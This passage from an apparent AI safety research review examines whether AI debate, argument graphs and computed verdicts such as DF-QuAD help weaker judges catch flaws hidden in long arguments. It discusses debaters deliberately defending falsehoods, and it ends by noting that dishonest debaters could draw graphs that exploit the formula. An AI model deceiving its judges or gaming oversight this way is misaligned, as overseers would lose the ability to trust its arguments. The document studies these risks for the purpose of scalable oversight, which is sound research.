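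With AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A result from human judges may therefore not hold when a weak model replaces them in training.

Half of the debaters in this study defended falsehoods on purpose, but none hid a flaw in a long argument. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, which is far too little space to set out 100 steps.

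In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had models use debate to decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 or Llama 2 contained a mistake. The mistakes had arisen naturally, and the models did not have to say which step was wrong.

The researchers scored the results with F2, a version of F1 that penalizes missed errors more heavily than false alarms. On GPT-4's answers, GPT-4o-mini working alone averaged 81.0 over ten runs. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B, with the two models assigned opposing verdicts and GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge, the score fell to 62.1. The debaters misinterpreted the task's requirements and made overconfident claims. When the researchers instead told the debaters to cooperate by supplying missing evidence and conceding correct points, the score was 83.5.

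This is weak evidence against AI debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The researchers prompted the debaters to compete rather than training them to, the models are old, and the judge was no weaker than the debaters. The cooperative version also depends on the debaters following instructions. If the debaters in the running example cooperated, the one who made the argument would admit that its conclusion is false, but a debater trained to win would have no reason to.

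None of these three studies planted a flaw in a long argument and had an honest debater look for it. Researchers could do this by having a third model plant the flaw and telling both debaters only that a flaw exists. If neither debater found it after a long search, the researchers would have an obfuscated argument whose flaw they knew. They could then show judges this argument alongside a sound one of the same form and measure how often the judges told them apart, with and without a graph.

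### Arguments divided into steps and drawn as graphs

Some evidence suggests that dividing an argument into steps helps models find errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) compares reasoning written as separate steps with reasoning written as continuous text. When models located an error in separate steps, the reasoning before that point was free of errors in 60–80% of cases, compared with at most 41.7% for continuous text. This may be partly because a list of steps has fewer places to choose from. The result agrees with the earlier finding that linking each step to its premises helps models check it.

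Links between steps can also spread false alarms. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to olympiad problems, a step counts as wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. Under such a rule, one mistaken objection can discredit everything that follows. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an example in ReasonDiag, a tool that helps people trace errors through a model's reasoning. The tool flagged the true statement that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 − 6), because it had retrieved a similar but different claim as evidence. That mistake led to a run of 18 flagged steps.

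A user could follow the links from all 18 flags back to that one statement and check it alone. A graph can save a judge this much work when many doubts have a common source. It can't do so in the running example, because the 100 subclaims don't depend on one another.

Safety engineers have more practical experience with such graphs. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough to use, and engineers often draw it as a graph of claims supported by evidence. Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments in 2006 and found fallacies in them, so writing an argument out carefully does not by itself remove bad reasoning. The fallacies had been overlooked, but reviewers could find them by reading.

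Some researchers have proposed computing a level of confidence from a safety case. Graydon and Holloway reviewed these techniques in 2017 and constructed counterexamples in which the techniques give implausible results. DF-QuAD has a similar problem when a modeller represents requirements that must all hold as separate supporters.

Safety engineers also record doubts as "defeaters", nodes that challenge a claim until somebody resolves them. The honest debater could add a defeater to assert that one of the 100 subclaims is false, so that a reader would notice the dispute before accepting the argument. But an opponent of the honest twin could add the same defeater, and only checking the subclaims would resolve it.

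## What have experiments with computed verdicts measured?

Several research groups have built systems in which a language model draws an argument graph and a semantics computes the answer from it. On most tests, the best systems' accuracy is within a few percentage points, above or below, of the model's accuracy when it answers directly. The graphs are small and contain no deliberately hidden flaws, so the results are a poor guide to obfuscated arguments.

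### From a claim to a verdict

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, set out the pipeline that many later systems follow. They call it an argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM. It decides whether a short claim is true in four steps:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a two-level version, it also writes an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven nodes instead of three.
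2. The model rates how likely each argument is to be valid, and the rating becomes the argument's base score.
3. DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim.
4. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim's final score is 0.75. Under DF-QuAD, a 0.15 lead for the supporting argument moves the claim only 15% of the way from its base score to 1, so the base score must have been about 0.71. Most of the final score therefore comes from the base score the model gave the claim. With a neutral base score of 0.5, the claim would have reached only 0.575.

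The accuracy figures show the same dependence. The table gives results for GPT-4o mini with one level of arguments, on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true.

| Type of claim | Direct answer | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at the model's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 74% | 81% |
| General knowledge needing several steps | 77% | 66% | 74% |
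| Medical exam questions | 74% | 62% | 71% |

When the claim starts at 0.5, the verdict depends only on the arguments, and accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than when the model answers directly. Starting from the model's own estimate instead recovers most of the loss.

Freedman and colleagues value the graph mainly because people can inspect and correct it. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because an attacking argument had a score of 0.9. A user who notices the fallacy in that argument can lower its score to 0.5, which corrects the verdict. They also prove that under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side never weakens the claim. So a judge who knows where the error is can correct the verdict by changing one number, but the judge in the running example doesn't know which number to change.

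### Predicting who wins a debate

Han and colleagues tested computed verdicts on transcripts of real debates and discussions. Their six datasets contain 2,186 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply changed an online forum user's mind or whether the petitioner won a Supreme Court case.

In their method, a language model takes the part of each speaker in turn and writes an argument for or against the proposed answer. Each simulated speaker then adds two second-level arguments, one supporting a first-level argument and one attacking a first-level argument. The model scores how sound each argument is and, separately, how well it bears on its target. The base score of the proposed answer comes from a decision model, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. DF-QuAD combines these numbers.

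| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.38% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, two levels | 64.64% |
| Han and colleagues' arguments, given to a language model as text | 73.92% |
| The same arguments, given to a language model as a graph with scores | 75.07% |
| The same arguments, with DF-QuAD computing the verdict | 78.41% |

The computed verdict was 1.42 percentage points more accurate than the decision model, or 31 more correct answers out of 2,186. The published percentages imply that 22 of those 31 came from the Supreme Court cases. On those cases, a majority vote among five direct answers was more accurate than the computed verdict, at 83.6% against 81.0%.

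The second level of arguments added 0.09 points, or two correct answers. Replacing the decision model's estimate with a neutral 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.66 points to 74.75%, below the decision model's accuracy alone. The graph therefore slightly improved a good initial estimate but could not replace it.

Computing the verdict with DF-QuAD also beat giving the same arguments to a language model, by 3.34 points when the model read them as a graph and 4.49 when it read them as text. The comparison with the text is uneven, because the model reading the text did not receive the decision model's estimate. When DF-QuAD also goes without that estimate, its lead over the text is only 0.83 points. The model reading the graph did receive the estimate, yet it was less accurate than the estimate alone. DF-QuAD's main advantage may be that it has to give the estimate its full weight, whereas a language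 model can discount it.

The graph helped most when the decision model's confidence in its answer was low. When confidence was at least 80%, DF-QuAD corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. On the remaining questions, it corrected 39 more errors than it introduced.

ArgLLM did poorly partly because Han and colleagues ran it with a neutral starting score and a single rating for each argument. Their own method scored 72.37% under the same restrictions. The remaining gap of almost eight points suggests that the score depends a lot on whether the arguments come from what the speakers said.

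### When the evidence does not conflict

Han and colleagues also tested grounded semantics on factual questions with passages retrieved from the web. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. It had, according to a CNET headline, but according to the article's text and a correction in TIME, vomiting caused the tear. A decision model gave the article's text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text attacks the headline, and grounded semantics leaves the headline out. A language model that had answered "yes" from the passages alone then correctly answered "no".

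Most questions had no such conflict to resolve. With ten passages per question, grounded semantics accepted all the evidence in 73.11% of cases in the CONFACT dataset, 81.91% in AVeriTeC and 93.50% in DeepFact-Bench. In those cases, its labels could not help the model choose between passages. Grounded semantics also accepts all 100 subclaims in the running example, so its labels cannot help choose between them either.

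On CONFACT, the language model was right 78.23% of the time when it saw only the passages. Its accuracy was 76.72% when it was also told which passages were accepted under grounded semantics, 78.52% when it was instead given the credibility scores that had determined the attacks, and 80.33% when it was given both. The acceptance labels improved accuracy only when the model also had the scores.

### Combining several models

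*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) merged arguments from three small open models into a single tree and used GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, to score them. Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, while adding a second level to the tree changed it by about one point in either direction. The best versions were more accurate than GPT-4o mini's direct answers on misconceptions (83.7% against 80.2%) and general knowledge (80.4% against 79.4%), but less accurate on medicine (73.3% against 76.0%).

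Ng and colleagues also compared their method with a debate in which one small model defended the correct verdict, another opposed it, and GPT-4o mini judged. On the misconceptions, the judge was right 82–84% of the time when Llama defended the truth against Phi, but only 59–68% when Phi defended it against Llama. Merging the two models' arguments in a tree gave about 82% accuracy without assigning either model a side, which is an advantage over a debate between unequal opponents. However, none of the arguments in the tree was written to deceive, and they leave adversarial models to future work.

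*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has three copies of a model argue for competing answers and build a tree of arguments for each answer. It then removes one arrow at a time and recomputes the arguments' strengths to find which arguments the decision depends on. With GPT-4o mini, the system beat a majority vote of three direct answers on most of seven benchmarks. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% and the better of two voting methods scored 82.4%. On medical questions, the better voting method scored slightly higher than *ARGORA*.

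Like influence scores, removing arrows can't locate the flaw in the running example, because all 100 subclaims affect the result equally.

### Training with the formula in the loop

The systems above use existing models without further training. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) instead used the semantics to train an 8-billion-parameter model. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so they could calculate how each base score had contributed to a wrong verdict and adjust the scoring model accordingly. They also rewarded a second model for writing arguments that led to correct verdicts, though this helped less.

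On 750 claims that were true, false or uncertain, trained scores raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. The best model trained to answer directly reached 65.9%. On a set of real-world claims, the best direct model scored higher than the best argumentative version, 48.5% to 47.1% (averaged over the three labels).

Training improved the verdicts but made the scores worse at tracking argument quality. The researchers tested whether the scoring model could rank arguments written to be of decreasing quality. The version that reached 67.7% accuracy on the 750 claims had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the intended order, compared with 0.88 for the untrained model. Adding training objectives for ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.92 but lowered accuracy to 58.4%. A judge should be careful about treating such scores as estimates of each step's reliability, because the training rewards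 any scores that produce the right final answer.

This training worked better than Guan and Hou's attempt with prover-estimator debate, but the task was easier because the graphs had only one level and no opponent was trying to exploit the scores.

### Can models reproduce a computed ranking from the text?

If a language model could work out from a transcript what a semantics would compute, drawing the graph would be less necessary. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, tested whether models can do this for QuAD, a predecessor of DF-QuAD. They took debates that people had turned into graphs, removed the arrows, and asked four models from 2024 to rank the arguments by strength. They compared each ranking with the one QuAD computes from the full graph, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

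The longest debates came from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. With the best of six prompting methods, the models' average correlation was 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, 0.28 for one with 33, and 0.33 for one with 39. The models were also better at recovering the arrows in the shortest act. Reordering the arguments without changing the graph generally lowered the correlation, which suggests that the models relied on the flow of the conversation. Newer models would probably do better, but 39 arguments is far fewer than an obfuscated argument might contain.

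A model can judge a debate well and still have a low correlation with QuAD's ranking. Sanayei and colleagues gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so QuAD ranks a false argument that nobody attacked above a true one that met a strong objection. A model that correctly identifies the false argument should rank the two differently.

*GRASP* (2026) has a similar limitation. A judge model scores how strongly each argument in a debate attacks every other, and a formula turns the scores into a ranking. The paper measures how well the rankings from different judge models agree. Agreement shows that the judges are consistent, but they can also agree because they all missed the same false step.

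### Why these tests leave out the running example

Many of the labels in these experiments don't record whether an argument is true. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a public debate on whether to accept performance-enhancing drugs in sport, support for accepting them rose by 19 points. The decision model estimated that side's chance of winning at 38.5%. The graph raised this to 52.6%, partly because two simulated rebuttals questioned whether emotional stories would convert undecided listeners. The system predicted the winner correctly, but this didn't require assessing whether either side's argument was sound. An obfuscated argument could also win over an audience, and a system trained on such labels would learn to accept it.

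The fact-checking datasets have labels for truth, but their claims are short. Freedman and colleagues designed ArgLLMs partly for claims that don't naturally divide into parts, such as whether it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. The arguments on each side of such a claim are alternative reasons, whereas an obfuscated argument has many parts that must all hold. A graph with one or two levels and a handful of nodes doesn't show how well a semantics works on an argument like that.

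The experiments also often reverse the relative strengths of the models. AI debate is meant for a judge who is weaker than the debaters, but in MArgE the model that scores the arguments is stronger than the ones that write them.

Two studies planted defects. Jin and colleagues gave their system a fabricated report of a ransomware attack that contained four inconsistencies. For example, the attackers announced the theft on the day the victim restored its systems, although such groups usually wait to keep their leverage. Three copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, working through the argument graph, found all four inconsistencies and called the report fabricated. One copy working alone found none, and two larger models also judged the report to be real. This is the nearest any of these systems has come to a test with hidden flaws, but it is a single case. Any of the four inconsistencies could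 have raised suspicion, and the comparison included no genuine report to check for false alarms. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the computed strengths from the effect of having three models discuss the report.

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted 404 structural defects, such as duplicate identifiers and circular support, in copies of 112 small argument graphs. A language model caught 96–100% of each type but also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, while a simple program caught every defect without a false alarm. The experiment did not test whether either could detect false premises. Bąba and Chudziak also point out that systems like ArgLLMs compute verdicts from base scores and arrows that nobody has checked.

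No one appears to have published a study that hides a false subclaim in a long argument, draws the argument as a graph and computes a verdict from it. Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers, but they did not use argumentation semantics.

### An experiment that would test it

A suitable experiment needs pairs of arguments that are identical except for the flaw. Placing the flaw at random is one way to ensure that nobody can locate it. Researchers could invent an archive of documents and write arguments in which each step reports what one document contains. A computer would randomly select which reports are false, and a judge could check a report by opening the document. Both debaters would know whether the conclusion is true but would not have seen the documents. This design satisfies Barnes and Christiano's conditions, including the requirement that the honest debater can't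 argue that an opponent would have found any flaw.

The arguments should differ in redundancy, meaning how many false steps it takes to overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol rejects fragile arguments whether or not they are sound, so an experiment with only fragile arguments might find that nothing helps, while one with only robust arguments might make the problem look solved.

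The table shows four arguments of nearly equal length. In the last three, the conclusion is that a majority of 99 documents support some claim. Each flawed version contains just enough false reports to make the conclusion false, and half of the arguments judges see are sound. The last column gives the highest average accuracy any judge could achieve by opening ten documents.

| Argument | False reports in the flawed version | Fractional block sensitivity | Highest possible accuracy |
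|---|---|---|---|
| 100 reports that must all be true | 1 | 100 | 55% |
| 51 of 99 documents said to be in favour | 2 | 25.5 | 68% |
| 60 of 99 said to be in favour | 11 | 5.5 | 95% |
| 66 of 99 said to be in favour | 17 | 3.9 | 98% |

A judge reaches these figures by opening ten documents that the debater says are in favour (or any ten, in the first row) and accepting the argument if all ten reports are true. For the first row, Li and colleagues' lower bound gives the same limit of 55%. The researchers should also vary the length of the argument. If every report must be true, ten checks allow perfect accuracy on an argument with ten steps, but at most 67% on one with 30 steps.

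Each judge would see an argument as text, as a graph, or as a graph with a computed verdict that changes after each check. All judges would get ten checks and read the same exchange, in which one debater says there is an error somewhere and the other denies it. The graph without a verdict is necessary because *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains* found that links between steps help models find errors even without a semantics. Comparing only text with a graph and verdict wouldn't show whether the links or the verdict had helped.

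No form can raise accuracy above the limits in the table, but a graph might bring judges closer to them. In the argument with 51 documents in favour, a judge who opens ten of the 99 at random will waste about half the checks on documents said to be against the claim, and will be right 60% of the time. A graph that shows which documents matter could raise this to 68%. In the argument where all 100 reports must be true, every report matters equally, so the graph is no better than the text for choosing which ones to check.

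The computed verdict could even lower accuracy. When all 100 reports must be true, a judge who follows the product rule will reject every sound argument, and one who follows the weakest link rule will accept every flawed argument in which the checks find nothing. The researchers should therefore report separately how often judges accept sound arguments and flawed ones. They could also show some judges a verdict computed from a graph that wrongly treats joint requirements as separate supporters, to find out whether they notice the mistake or follow the number.

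Judges should be able to reject an argument without endorsing the opposite conclusion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a format that allows this, in which the judge marks each debater as correct or incorrect and states a confidence between 0.5 and 1 for each verdict.

The differences are small, so the researchers would need about 560 independent verdicts for each form to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68% at the usual 5% significance level. AI judges could supply these cheaply, but the experiments on debate and false beliefs showed that a weak model can respond to debate quite differently from a person.

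Invented documents make the limits exact, but steps in real arguments vary in how plausible they look. A second stage could use arguments from mathematics or physics with planted flaws that both debaters had failed to find after a long search. A model would have to draw the graphs of these arguments. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* does this by asking GPT-5 to list, for each step, the earlier steps that it directly relies on and that are enough to verify it. The researchers should compare some of the model's graphs with ones drawn by experts, because a missing arrow could hide the step that matters.

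In the last stage, debaters trained to win would draw the graphs themselves. They would know the formula in advance, so a dishonest debater could draw a graph that exploits it. The opponent could object to the graph, and the judge would have to spend some of the ten checks on whether it represents the argument correctly.
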